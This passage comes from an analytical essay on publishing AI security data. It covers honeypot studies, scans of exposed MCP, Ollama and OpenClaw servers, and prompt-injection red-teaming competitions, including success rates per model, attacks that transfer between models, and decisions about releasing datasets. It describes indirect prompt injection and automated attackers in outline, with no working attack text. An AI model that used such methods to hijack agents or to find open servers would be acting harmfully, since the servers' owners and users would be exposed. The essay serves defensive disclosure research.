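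Cohen and Fogel say that attackers also use search engines, and that attempts to attack a server begin within hours of its appearance in the results. Their evidence is that the marketplace tested servers two to eight hours after public scanning activity, but they acknowledge that the marketplace could instead have been running its own scans.

A target list saves attackers more work when the servers are harder to find. Ollama normally answers on a standard port, a numbered channel that a scanner can try at every address. On the last day of their survey, Xu and colleagues found 16,059 exposed copies, or about one for every 270,000 IPv4 addresses. A list would spare an attacker the search, but scanning every address is now so quick that it would save little work for anyone who knows how to scan. MCP servers are harder to find, so a complete list would save even a skilled attacker considerable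 work, unless a search engine already offers one. Censys already identifies MCP servers, so another list would help attackers mainly by including servers that Censys had missed.

An overall figure saves none of this work and can at most lead an attacker to search for MCP servers instead of something else. Attackers were already interested in MCP servers before some of the best-known counts. GreyNoise reported growing numbers of scans for them in late 2025. By late January 2026, a separate campaign looking for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic that Cohen and Fogel recorded. Censys counted MCP services three months later, so its count cannot have started this interest, though it may have added to it.

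### No before-and-after record

No published honeypot study seems to compare attacks on AI services before and after an exposure report came out, so nobody can say how much publishing an overall figure redirects attackers' attention.

Activity on the MCP decoy that OffSeq describes rose from 39 uses of its tools in May 2026 to 877 by mid-July, soon after Censys made its count, but the count may not have caused the rise. The decoy has no record from before the count, and attackers need time to find any new server. Only 24 addresses exploited it, so one or two busy intruders could also account for the whole rise. GreyNoise's decoys from the previous autumn cannot serve as the baseline because they were different machines with different tools.

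*SIPHON* hints that publicity can redirect attackers. One model of D-Link camera received the most web traffic, and the researchers conjectured that this was because of a recent news report about flaws in its software. That report named a product, so it resembles a breakdown by product more than an overall figure for how common flaws are. Attackers can respond quickly to flaws in named products. The first recorded attack on Heartbleed came within a day of disclosure, and attackers tried a newly disclosed flaw on Zenity's decoy gateways within five days. Both disclosures described a particular flaw, so they gave attackers something to use as well as a reason to look.

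Xu and colleagues' daily counts cover a whole year, but they measure exposed servers, not attacks. The number of exposed Ollama servers fell by 32% between late April and July 2025, then climbed back almost to its peak by February 2026. A report published just before such a swing could easily have seemed to cause it, as with the Heartbleed repairs.

Elzer and colleagues have released their decoy's code, so other researchers could run several copies, alongside decoys for other products, until the next report on Ollama comes out. The threefold difference between their twin decoys suggests one or two copies would not be enough.

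### What decoys miss

Honeypots attract people who will attack any server they can find. They provide little evidence about targeted attacks, because someone who wants a particular bank's customer records will go to the bank's own systems. They also provide very little evidence about prompt injection through emails or web pages, since a honeypot usually has no user whose mail it reads. Elzer and colleagues saw no attacks of that kind in 84 days. The evidence also excludes most hosted agents, because outside researchers cannot set up a convincing copy of a large company's service.

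Skilled attackers may also recognise a decoy and leave. The decoys built for *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitate model servers, MCP servers and an agent gateway, and give only prepared answers. This keeps attackers from running anything, but a visitor who asks a question that requires reasoning can tell that no model is there. Skilled attackers are the most likely to check, so such decoys probably undercount them.

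Session totals exaggerate the danger because much scanning does no harm. Researchers and search engines scan too, and it is often impossible to tell a scanner's motive from its traffic. According to Izhikevich and colleagues, GreyNoise classified 78% of the scanning addresses it encountered in 2022 as "unknown". Heavy traffic may not indicate interest, either. The two simpler decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran received more than twice as many requests as the two more realistic ones, apparently because automated programs kept retrying. Small numbers can matter more, as when attackers took three credentials from the MCP decoy in OffSeq's alert and later tried them on a live cloud account.

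Most of the commercial records come from companies that sell protection against these attacks, and they decide what to publish. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes several serious attacks in detail but doesn't give the number of decoys or the total number of sessions, so readers cannot tell how common the attacks were. Cohen and Fogel call all 35,000 of their sessions attacks, although many were reconnaissance. Their average of 972 sessions a day also doesn't match that total, since it would give about 38,900 over the 40 days they report. GreyNoise did publish an unalarming result, reporting that nothing much had happened to its MCP decoys. Outsiders cannot check most of these totals, but Elzer and colleagues released their dataset, so anyone can recount its requests using a stricter definition of an attack.

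## Scans of deployed AI agents: figures, methods and what was withheld

Honeypots record who looks for AI services, but researchers have to scan the internet to learn how many real services can be found. Two of the main scans of MCP servers produced figures that seem to conflict but measure different things. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that 40.55% of servers required no login. Two months later, Padilla found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way for a user to give one program access to an account on another service without sharing a password.

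### Servers without OAuth and servers without any login

Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 candidates from the search engines FOFA and Shodan. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 had no login, 2,312 required a fixed key or token, and 2,428 used OAuth.

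A server that requires a fixed key has a login but no OAuth, so Padilla's figure includes it and the 40.55% does not. In the earlier study, 5,545 servers lacked OAuth, which is the measure Padilla used.

| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No login of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

Much of the remaining gap in the first row could come from how Padilla chose servers. Padilla's search program confirmed a server only if it completed the opening exchange, and set aside any that answered with a login error. This removed many well-protected servers before testing began. Removing about four in five of the servers with OAuth, and no others, would be enough to raise 69.5% to 91.8%.

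Padilla counted open servers in only one of four rounds, and found that 106 of 464 required no credentials. That is a little over half the share in the earlier study, even though Padilla's method should have favoured open servers. The reason is unclear, but Padilla's eleven sources included directories where developers advertise their servers, and those developers may be more careful than the average owner.

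Padilla's paper is easy to misread because at one point it calls 91.8% the rate of unauthenticated servers. Adversa AI, a security company, then reported that 91.8% of the servers had no authentication at all. An attacker who believed this would expect about four times as many open servers as Padilla counted.

### How Zhou and colleagues chose 119 servers

Zhou and colleagues also tested in depth 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and found at least one flaw in every one. They started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown program sign itself up, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, 7 that behaved oddly and 573 that they could not test. Of the 573, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and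 50 did not actually support registration.

The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. Their software raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 of them by hand. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let a stranger register a program without any check on where the server would send the user's login approval.

That flaw can exist only on servers with dynamic client registration, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 119 servers because they had this feature. Only 46% of the OAuth servers advertised it. Even if the 119 were typical of that group, about 44% of all OAuth servers would have the flaw, compared with 96% of those tested. Servers behind company access controls may also have been safer than those the researchers could reach.

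These flaws are also less immediately dangerous than a missing login. To exploit most of them, an attacker has to trick a user into opening a link and approving a request, while anyone can use a server with no login straight away.

Of the 1,118 servers, 387 (more than a third) were extra copies or the same server under another address. The larger survey may have the same problem, because the researchers removed duplicates from its list of 7,973 only when the address and port were the same. If the open servers included the same share of copies, there would be about 2,100 distinct ones instead of 3,233. Removing the copies could raise or lower the 40.55%, depending on which kind of server is duplicated more often.

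### What Padilla's 68 advisories measure

Padilla confirmed 640 servers over the four rounds and ran the full set of Corvus tests on 414. The others had gone offline, rejected the tests or sent replies that Corvus could not use. Corvus flagged 38 servers for passing unsafe commands to the underlying system and 47 for problems with the descriptions agents use to learn what a tool does. Padilla warns that such counts are estimates, because nobody has yet measured how often each test is wrong.

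Padilla checked the strongest findings by hand, then filed 68 vulnerabilities as GitHub Security Advisories, which let researchers report flaws privately to the code's maintainers. 68 divided by 414 is not the share of vulnerable servers, because one server can have several vulnerabilities and one flawed package can run on many servers. Padilla acknowledges that the paper also rests on one person's judgement.

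### From 93 confirmed vulnerabilities to a range

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security brand, examined the published code of about 19,000 open-source servers. These can include the local servers that scans miss.

An AI agent based on Google's Gemini model flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers had the same model remove obvious mistakes, which left just over 15,000. They picked 2,287 of these at random and gave them to a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser then reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable. More than half of the 438 were irrelevant in context. For example, the agent reported a flaw that would let an attacker change a database, but the server already let every user change it.

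The 93 confirmed cases are 4.1% of the 2,287 candidates. Oliveira and Fiser applied this percentage to the 19,000 repositories, the online folders that hold each project's code, and estimated that about 770 were exploitable. Chance variation in the sample gave a range of 630 to 940, and allowing for reviewers' mistakes lowered the bottom of the range to about 600. The top depends mostly on the 1,849 candidates that the second agent rejected, which nobody checked by hand. The researchers assumed the agent kept at least 60% of the real vulnerabilities. If it kept exactly 60%, the true number is 1.67 times as high, which raises the top of the range to about 1,650 (940 × 1.67, plus a little for reviewers' mistakes).

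The 4.1% is a share of flagged vulnerabilities, so this calculation should apply it to the 15,000 flagged vulnerabilities, not the 19,000 repositories. That gives about 610 vulnerabilities, with a range of roughly 470 to 1,300 after the same allowances for error. The number of affected repositories would be lower, because some have more than one vulnerability. The 93 confirmed cases, for example, seem to have come from 68 repositories.

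The researchers could have narrowed the range with little effort by checking some of the rejected candidates. If they had reviewed a random 200 and found four real vulnerabilities, then instead of assuming a figure, they could have estimated that the agent wrongly rejected about 37 real vulnerabilities and kept 72% of all the real ones.

An earlier TrendAI report put the share of exploitable repositories at 4% to 20%. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues did not explain the upper figure, but it is close to the 19.1% of candidates that the second agent kept before the manual review. A 20% share would be about 3,800 repositories.

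All of this is consistent with the finding that two in five live servers have no login. Oliveira and Fiser deliberately did not count a missing login as a vulnerability, and many of the repositories they studied may have few or no users.

### Counting services, addresses and agents

Censys counted 12,520 MCP services only four days after it started scanning for them, and more than 21,000 eight days later. The increase probably came more from the new scan finding services it had missed than from new servers. Padilla's figure of over 21,000 public endpoints also comes from Censys, so it does not independently confirm the count.

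Censys could list only servers that could be identified without a login, so its count of 12,520 should be compared with the 3,233 open servers that Zhou and colleagues found, not with their total of 7,973. Censys may have found more partly because it counted services at the same address separately, including 177 at a single address. It also found 4,823 services that respond only to a visitor who knows the server's name as well as its numerical address. Censys never ran any of the tools, so some may require a key to use.

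Censys counted 687 services with tools for controlling the underlying system, and Padilla's paper later reported the same number of tools that could run system commands without a login. The match may be a coincidence, but Padilla's figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Its last three rounds found 17, 41 and 35 servers with such tools. Even if no server appeared twice, those servers would have to average more than seven such tools each. Censys found only about 90 servers with tools whose names plainly referred to running commands.

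Counts of exposed Ollama servers differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. Girnus and colleagues used Shodan to find nearly 230,000 servers that had hosted Ollama at some point between September and mid-December 2025. Just over 113,000 of them answered simple queries as expected. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 exposed copies on a single day in 2026. Both counts could describe a similar population. If 16,000 servers are online at any time and each stays for ten days on average, a scanner will find about 184,000 different ones in 105 days.

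OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can read its owner's email and use other accounts, spread even faster. Its name changed twice in January 2026, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that exposed copies rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Several scanners produced the later counts.

| Scanner | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
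|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with either of the two older names in the title |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different copies seen on the default port over 13 days |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | 40,214 | Copies at 28,663 addresses |
| SecurityScorecard | Later in February | Over 135,000 | Copies on a live dashboard |
| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Copies on four ports in recent scans |

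The Bitsight figure comes from Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. The first SecurityScorecard figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. According to Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy*, another outlet later reported more than 220,000 copies on the same dashboard.

Censys found that most exposed copies of OpenClaw still required a token, so an exposed copy was not necessarily open to everyone. Estimates of how many were vulnerable also depend on the definition. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, while Penligent cited SecurityScorecard figures for 9 February showing that an attacker might be able to run code at 15,200 of 42,900 addresses, or 35%.

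### Exposure after publication

If published figures lead owners to act, later scans should find fewer exposed servers than they otherwise would have. The most direct repeat count of MCP servers instead found more. TrendAI's *MCP Security*, published in July 2025, reported 492 servers with neither a login nor encryption, and TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reported 1,467. Girnus and colleagues also gave 1,467 for the second half of 2025, so the increase probably took only a few months.

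Exposure kept growing after the warning, but the warning may have slowed the growth. MCP was spreading quickly, and TrendAI did not publish the total number of servers in either count. If the total had risen from 1,000 to 5,000, for example, the exposed share would have fallen from 49% to 29% while the number of exposed servers tripled.

The choice of scanner can reverse the apparent trend for OpenClaw. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a post on the security blog CyberDesserts, compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 copies in February with Censys's count of 63,070 on 31 March. It calculated a fall of about 53% and partly credited public scrutiny and repeated warnings. But Censys's own count had almost tripled since January, though its search had also changed. The January search looked for two page titles, while the March search looked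 for a product label on four ports. These counts therefore can't show whether exposure rose or fell after the February reports.

Even a real fall in the number of exposed agents could have had other causes. Interest in OpenClaw may have faded, and on 11 March the Chinese authorities restricted its use in government agencies and state-run companies. CyberDesserts also points out that an agent disappears from the count when its owner closes the public port, but it may still have all its access to files and accounts.

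OpenClaw's developers stopped letting people run it without a password or token in the first version under the new name, released around 30 January. Censys took its count the next day, so that count cannot have prompted the change, though earlier criticism may have. The protection was limited, because Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password and that people were still installing the Moltbot version, which could run without a password.

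The two main MCP studies used samples too different to compare meaningfully. Zhou and colleagues reported 40.55% in May and Padilla reported 22.8% in July, which readers could mistake for a fall of nearly half after publication. Zhou and colleagues did not report a second scan.

Padilla's advisories could provide better evidence of repairs. When the paper came out, 19 of the 68 were public and 49 were under a 90-day embargo, with a batch due in October 2026. It is unclear whether that batch appeared on time, and the response rates and repair times that Padilla promised do not seem to be public yet. Early on, some developers released a patch within 24 hours, others did not reply for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running on public servers.

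Padilla published each of the 19 advisories either when the maintainer responded or when the embargo ended, so the total doesn't show how many vulnerabilities were fixed. The paper describes three in detail, and the maintainers had fixed all three. But they were responding to private reports about their own code, so even complete repair data would not show what effect publishing the percentages had.

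### Servers that vanish

Of the 464 servers Padilla had confirmed, 193 (41.6%) stopped responding between 21 and 24 July. Padilla suggests that many were temporary test copies, restarted web apps or developers' laptops. A count of exposed servers published on 21 July could therefore have fallen by about two fifths when the same addresses were scanned three days later, even if nobody had fixed anything. The same code can also reappear at a new address with the same flaw.

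Some of the servers may not have vanished. Padilla's last round found only 25 new servers, although the candidate list had grown by 4%. If servers were constantly coming and going, arrivals should have roughly matched departures. In the previous three days, the number of confirmed servers had more than tripled, from 140 to 464, while the candidate list grew by only 13%. Connection problems or changes to the search program could explain part of both swings, so 41.6% may overstate the true turnover.

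Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous, 9 (22%) disappeared, compared with 43% of the rest. Padilla describes those nine in the introduction as fixed or taken down, but acknowledges in the results section that disappearance alone cannot confirm a repair. If the most dangerous servers do stay online longer, a published list of them would stay useful to attackers for longer.

A better measure would count repairs only among the servers that remain online. Suppose a scanner finds 100 open servers, and three days later 42 have disappeared, 55 are still open and 3 now require a login. Counting every change as a repair gives a rate of 45%, but among the 58 servers that the scanner can still check, the rate is about 5%. This lower rate leaves out owners who switched off a server because of a warning, so researchers should also check whether servers disappear more often when their figures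 have been published.

### What each team released

| Source | Most specific detail released | Details withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | CVE numbers and outlines of three attacks | Names and addresses of servers |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Names of seven repositories with exploitable flaws | Which flaw each repository has |
| Censys, on MCP | Live search queries and one server's address | A full printed list of addresses |
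| Cruz | Counts of OpenClaw by country and industry | Addresses and owners |
| Padilla | Programs for finding and testing servers | Details of 49 advisories |

Zhou and colleagues replaced server names with asterisks but printed CVE numbers beside some of them, so anyone can look up those products once the CVE records are public. This seems acceptable, because the researchers had already reported the flaws to the vendors. Padilla's comparison of earlier studies wrongly lists Zhou and colleagues as having disclosed nothing. Withholding names matters more for the thousands of open servers without a CVE, whose owners may not know that anything is wrong, and the researchers did withhold those names.

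Oliveira and Fiser's decision to name seven repositories is harder to defend. They named them in a table about how much of the code AI tools had written, which they could have shown without names. They do not say whether the maintainers had received a warning or released a patch. They leave out the individual flaws, but the code is public, and they had just shown that AI agents can search such code for vulnerabilities. Users of the seven programs gain a reason to be careful, but they can't do much without knowing which versions are affected.

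Censys's breakdown by hosting company probably helped defenders more than its search queries did. Eight networks hosted 5,183 of the 12,520 services (41%), so a few companies could warn a large share of the owners. Censys could have sent each company its own list privately and published only the totals. Instead, it linked to live search queries for each type of tool, including tools that run commands or read databases. It also printed the address of one server that offered hacking tools and described another that seemed to be running on a personal laptop.

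Publishing a search query for OpenClaw probably does less harm, because the program normally uses one known port, which attackers can scan themselves. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy on that port, who saw the first probes within minutes. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that showed trends and types of vulnerability, updated every 15 minutes. Frequent updates to a total do little to help an attacker find a particular agent.

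Padilla released the most, publishing both Corvus and Petrel, the program that gathers candidates from the eleven sources and confirms which are MCP servers. With Petrel, attackers don't have to find the servers themselves, as they would if only an overall figure were published. An owner who already knows their server's address needs only Corvus. Corvus tests any address the user enters, and the paper describes no check that the user owns the server.

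Both programs were public while 49 of the vulnerabilities they had helped to find were still under embargo, which added to the risk. Keeping the advisories private protects the maintainers less if anyone can run the same tests on the same servers. Corvus also includes tests that try to overload a server, which Padilla considered too harmful to run on other people's live systems.

Releasing a testing tool still lets other researchers check Padilla's results, which matters for a study by one person, and lets developers test a server before putting it online. Companies can add Corvus to their routine checks because its reports use a standard format that other security software can read. Skilled attackers could write similar tests themselves, probably with help from a language model. But Padilla could have kept most of these benefits by leaving the overload tests out of Corvus at first, limiting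 it to servers whose owners had proved they controlled them, and holding Petrel back until the embargoes ended.

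## Attack competitions and benchmarks: which datasets were released

Researchers can safely scan strangers' agents for a missing login but not for prompt injection, so competitions invite people to attack agents in simulated environments. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary job, such as checking a user's email, and specifies a harmful action that participants try to make it take. They write an attack, see how the agent responds and try again. Software usually decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the organisers calculate the share that did.

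### Two competitions on one platform

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a competition with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents based on 22 language models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants could address an agent directly as its user, or hide instructions in outside material that the agent would read (indirect prompt injection). On average, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%.

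A successor competition covered only indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants did not know which model they were attacking, so the models' reputations are unlikely to explain the gap. Gray Swan held this competition in late 2025 and five more rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Reflection AI model.

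The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked some vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Even so, the results could save attackers the work of measuring success rates themselves. The competition published an attack success rate for each named model, and the weakest model's rate was 17 times the strongest's. Buyers can use the same rates to choose a safer model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists this as one benefit of such contests. It comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the results.

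### Attempts, scenarios and agents

The average success rate for indirect prompt injection was 27.1% in the first competition and 3.2% in the second, but the first figure is a share of user sessions, which can each include several attempts, and the second is a share of attempts. The difference therefore doesn't show that indirect prompt injection became about eight times harder. In 2025, about 3.4% of all attempts, direct and indirect, succeeded. In the later competition, participants chose which attempts to submit for judging, and dividing the successes by the 67,634 submissions instead of all the attempts would give a rate of 12.8%.

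The share of attacks that succeed also differs from the share of scenarios in which an agent fails. In an invented example, people attack two agents 100 times in each of ten scenarios.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 50, all in one scenario | 10, one in each scenario |
| Rate per attempt | 5% | 1% |
| Share of scenarios with a success | 10% | 100% |
| Failed at least once | Yes | Yes |

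Agent A looks worse than agent B per attempt but better per scenario. A company that never uses agent A for the one job it fails at might reasonably prefer agent A.

Knowing that every agent failed at least once does not distinguish robust agents from weak ones, and such a result is almost inevitable in a large competition. An agent that resists 99.9% of attacks would still be expected to fail about 12 times in 12,000 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 faced roughly that many attempts. The Decoder used this measure in its headline about the 2025 competition, *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The actual result was worse, as Zou and colleagues found that participants repeatedly broke every model across all the target behaviours. In the later competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13.

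Average attack success rates can hide large differences between scenarios. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a competition in which people submitted attacking and defending programs. In a test of 21 scenarios with 50 attacks each, seven had success rates above 70% and three had no successful attacks.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. A July 2026 post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives benchmark scores for one attempt and for fifteen. Attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. If every attempt on GPT 5.6 Sol had the same independent chance of success, the rate within fifteen would have been about 38%. The actual rate of 20.0% suggests that attacks on some targets almost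 always fail.

Success rates per attempt also give the most weight to the people who try most often. Microsoft's *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which reports on a competition to attack a simulated email assistant, offers an alternative measure, the share of teams that succeed. If nine teams succeed on their first attempt and a tenth fails 900 times, the success rate per attempt is about 1%, but 90% of teams succeeded.

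### Attacks that work on several models

After the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks found on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 but worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. In a talk on the 2025 competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

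These percentages are rough because each attack ran only once per model. With 44 attacks, chance alone could move a rate of 50% by about 15 points either way. Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally broken. But the pattern is strong enough to matter for disclosure, since an attack that works on the safest model probably endangers the customers of every other vendor.

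A few participants found the most reusable attacks. One person produced a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Publishing such an attack would give everyone something that perhaps only a few people could have discovered, which is a reason to keep it private under Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession.

### What the organisers released

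| Source | Published | Withheld or shared privately |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Success rates and a few example attacks | A benchmark of 4,700 attacks |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Scenarios, judging software and 95 attacks | Most attacks, shared with some vendors and two governments |
| Bazinska and colleagues | Benchmark software and weaker attacks | The strongest 210 attacks |
| Pfister and colleagues | 279,000 prompts and code | No prompts apparently withheld |
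| *LLMail-Inject* | All 208,095 prompts | No prompts |

Zou and colleagues wrote of releasing their benchmark and planned to publish the test cases. But they also said they intended to keep the benchmark as a private leaderboard, to stop vendors from tuning their models to known attacks and to prevent misuse.

Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received all the data, and other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) explained that the companies could use their share to train defences, and that withholding the rest from them would keep the benchmark useful.

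Under this arrangement, if a participant broke Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic received the attack, but OpenAI did not unless somebody had also used it on an OpenAI model or an open-weight one. Yet the transfer results show that such an attack would often work on other companies' models. The organisers could have sent each vendor every attack that succeeded on its models in the reruns, including those that participants first found on other models.

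The 95 published attacks all worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models, which run only on their vendors' machines. Dziemian considered the attacks safe to publish for that reason, but they may still endanger people who run Qwen3 VL themselves. These users most need time to protect themselves, because Alibaba cannot update every downloaded copy. However, attackers can already test their own copies unobserved, so publishing these attacks adds less danger than publishing 95 attacks on a hosted agent.

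The security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute chose to publish the weaker attacks from *Breaking Agent Backbones* and withhold the stronger ones. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected 194,331 attacks for the paper from 947 people playing a hacking game. They argued that each attack was too closely fitted to its scenario to reuse easily elsewhere, and that the benefits to defenders outweighed the remaining risk. They were contacting the affected model providers before the release so that the providers could improve their models first. This is close to coordinated disclosure, although a company that builds an agent on someone else's model would not have received the warning.

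Withholding the best attacks made the public dataset less useful for testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the withheld attacks scored 0.56 on average and the published ones 0.18. A developer who tests an agent only with the public attacks could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

Lakera had been less cautious with its earlier game, Gandalf, in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) published the raw prompts on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The organisers of Microsoft's competition also released everything, even though it concerned an assistant that could act on a user's behalf. They had noted that researchers proposed many defences but rarely tested them systematically against attackers who adapt. A full record of how people adapted makes such tests easier.

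Some attack data never reaches the public. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan also runs private competitions for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual protections, and that participants sign nondisclosure agreements. For open datasets, researchers can avoid the question of what participants discovered by writing the attacks themselves. *INFUSE* (2026) did this for 56 scenarios and released its software and records of the agents' behaviour under licences that allow reuse.

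### Use by defenders

Defenders have used some of the published data. Microsoft's team used attacks from the first phase of its competition to build defences for the second. The paper on *AprielGuard* (2025), a safety filter, lists successful prompts from Gandalf among its data. Reflection AI included the Gray Swan competition in the safety evaluation of its Beam model. CAISI expects the data it received to improve its own security tests.

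It is harder to show that the data made agents safer. Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time against the rerun attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google released Gemini 3 Pro at about the time of the competition, so the company can hardly have trained it on the results. In the July 2026 scores, Claude Opus 5 failed within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had received attack data by then, but AI companies also generate their own. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes a model that the company trained to find such attacks automatically. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the competition data.

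A larger collection of attacks does not always produce a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. At worst, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tests, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. The larger collection did worse in three of four comparisons, probably because many of its attacks were variations on the same idea. Forty tests is a small sample, and machines made these attacks, but people also repeat themselves. Keeping only each Gandalf player's last prompt at each level reduces the 279,000 prompts to 36,000. Organisers might therefore provide most of the benefit to vendors by sharing a few hundred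 varied attacks.

### Use by attackers

No public report seems to trace a real attack to a competition dataset. This is only weak evidence that attackers don't use these datasets, because a victim who finds a hidden instruction in an email has little reason to search 208,095 old prompts for it. Honeypots would probably miss such attacks too.

An updated version of *LLMail-Inject* replays attacks from the competition on later models. Anyone who downloads the dataset can do the same, either to test their own assistant or to choose an attack on someone else's.

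Published attacks lose value as models improve. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed sets of attacks stopped being a serious test in mid-2025, and that even human attackers may be running out of attacks that work against the newest models. Yet their own automated attacker reliably broke models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. A criminal with a similar system would gain little from an old dataset, because the system could generate new attacks that work better. A less skilled criminal might still use the dataset against agents running older models.

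Withholding the attacks does not stop others from recreating them. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) used 20 of Gray Swan's published scenarios to train an automated attacker and the other 21 to test it. It was meant to help developers find weaknesses, but criminals could use the scenarios in the same way. Training an attacker takes more skill and computing power than copying a working attack, so keeping the attacks private still offers some protection. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, which makes each strong attack harder to replace.

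### Checking results without training to the test

Open data would help settle disagreements between studies. Bazinska and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering generally made them safer, whereas Zou and colleagues had found little consistent effect. The difference could come from the models, the scenarios or the attacks, but outsiders cannot check by running both sets of attacks on the same models. They also cannot recount the 8,648 successes in the later competition, although they can examine the judging software. The two government institutes have the full data, but both advised on the competition's scoring and the paper, so they are not entirely independent.

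Once attacks are public, a vendor can train a model to recognise them without making it safer in general. If a model learns to refuse 100 published attacks, the success rate of those attacks falls to zero, but a new attack may work as well as before. Private sharing creates a milder version of this problem. The companies that received Gray Swan's data can train on attacks closely related to those in the benchmark, while a smaller company outside the competition cannot. A participating company's better score might partly reflect its access to the data.

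New tests protect a benchmark better than permanent secrecy does. *Adaptive Adversaries* gave competitors ten scenarios for development and scored them on 21 others, and Gray Swan planned new scenarios for each round. Once a new round has replaced an old one, publishing the old attacks no longer spoils the benchmark. Organisers could also wait to publish until current hosted models resist most of those attacks. Publication would then mainly help researchers check past results, but people who still run older open-weight models would remain at risk, and they may never install a safer version.

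## Published AI exploits: how vendors and attackers responded

Organisers of attack competitions can agree with vendors in advance on what to release, but someone who finds a flaw in a product already in use has to approach its vendor. The vendor may fix the flaw, deny that it is a flaw, or never reply. Public cases from 2023 to 2026 include all three responses, and investigators have confirmed attacks in only a few of these cases.

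### Flaws that the vendor could fix centrally

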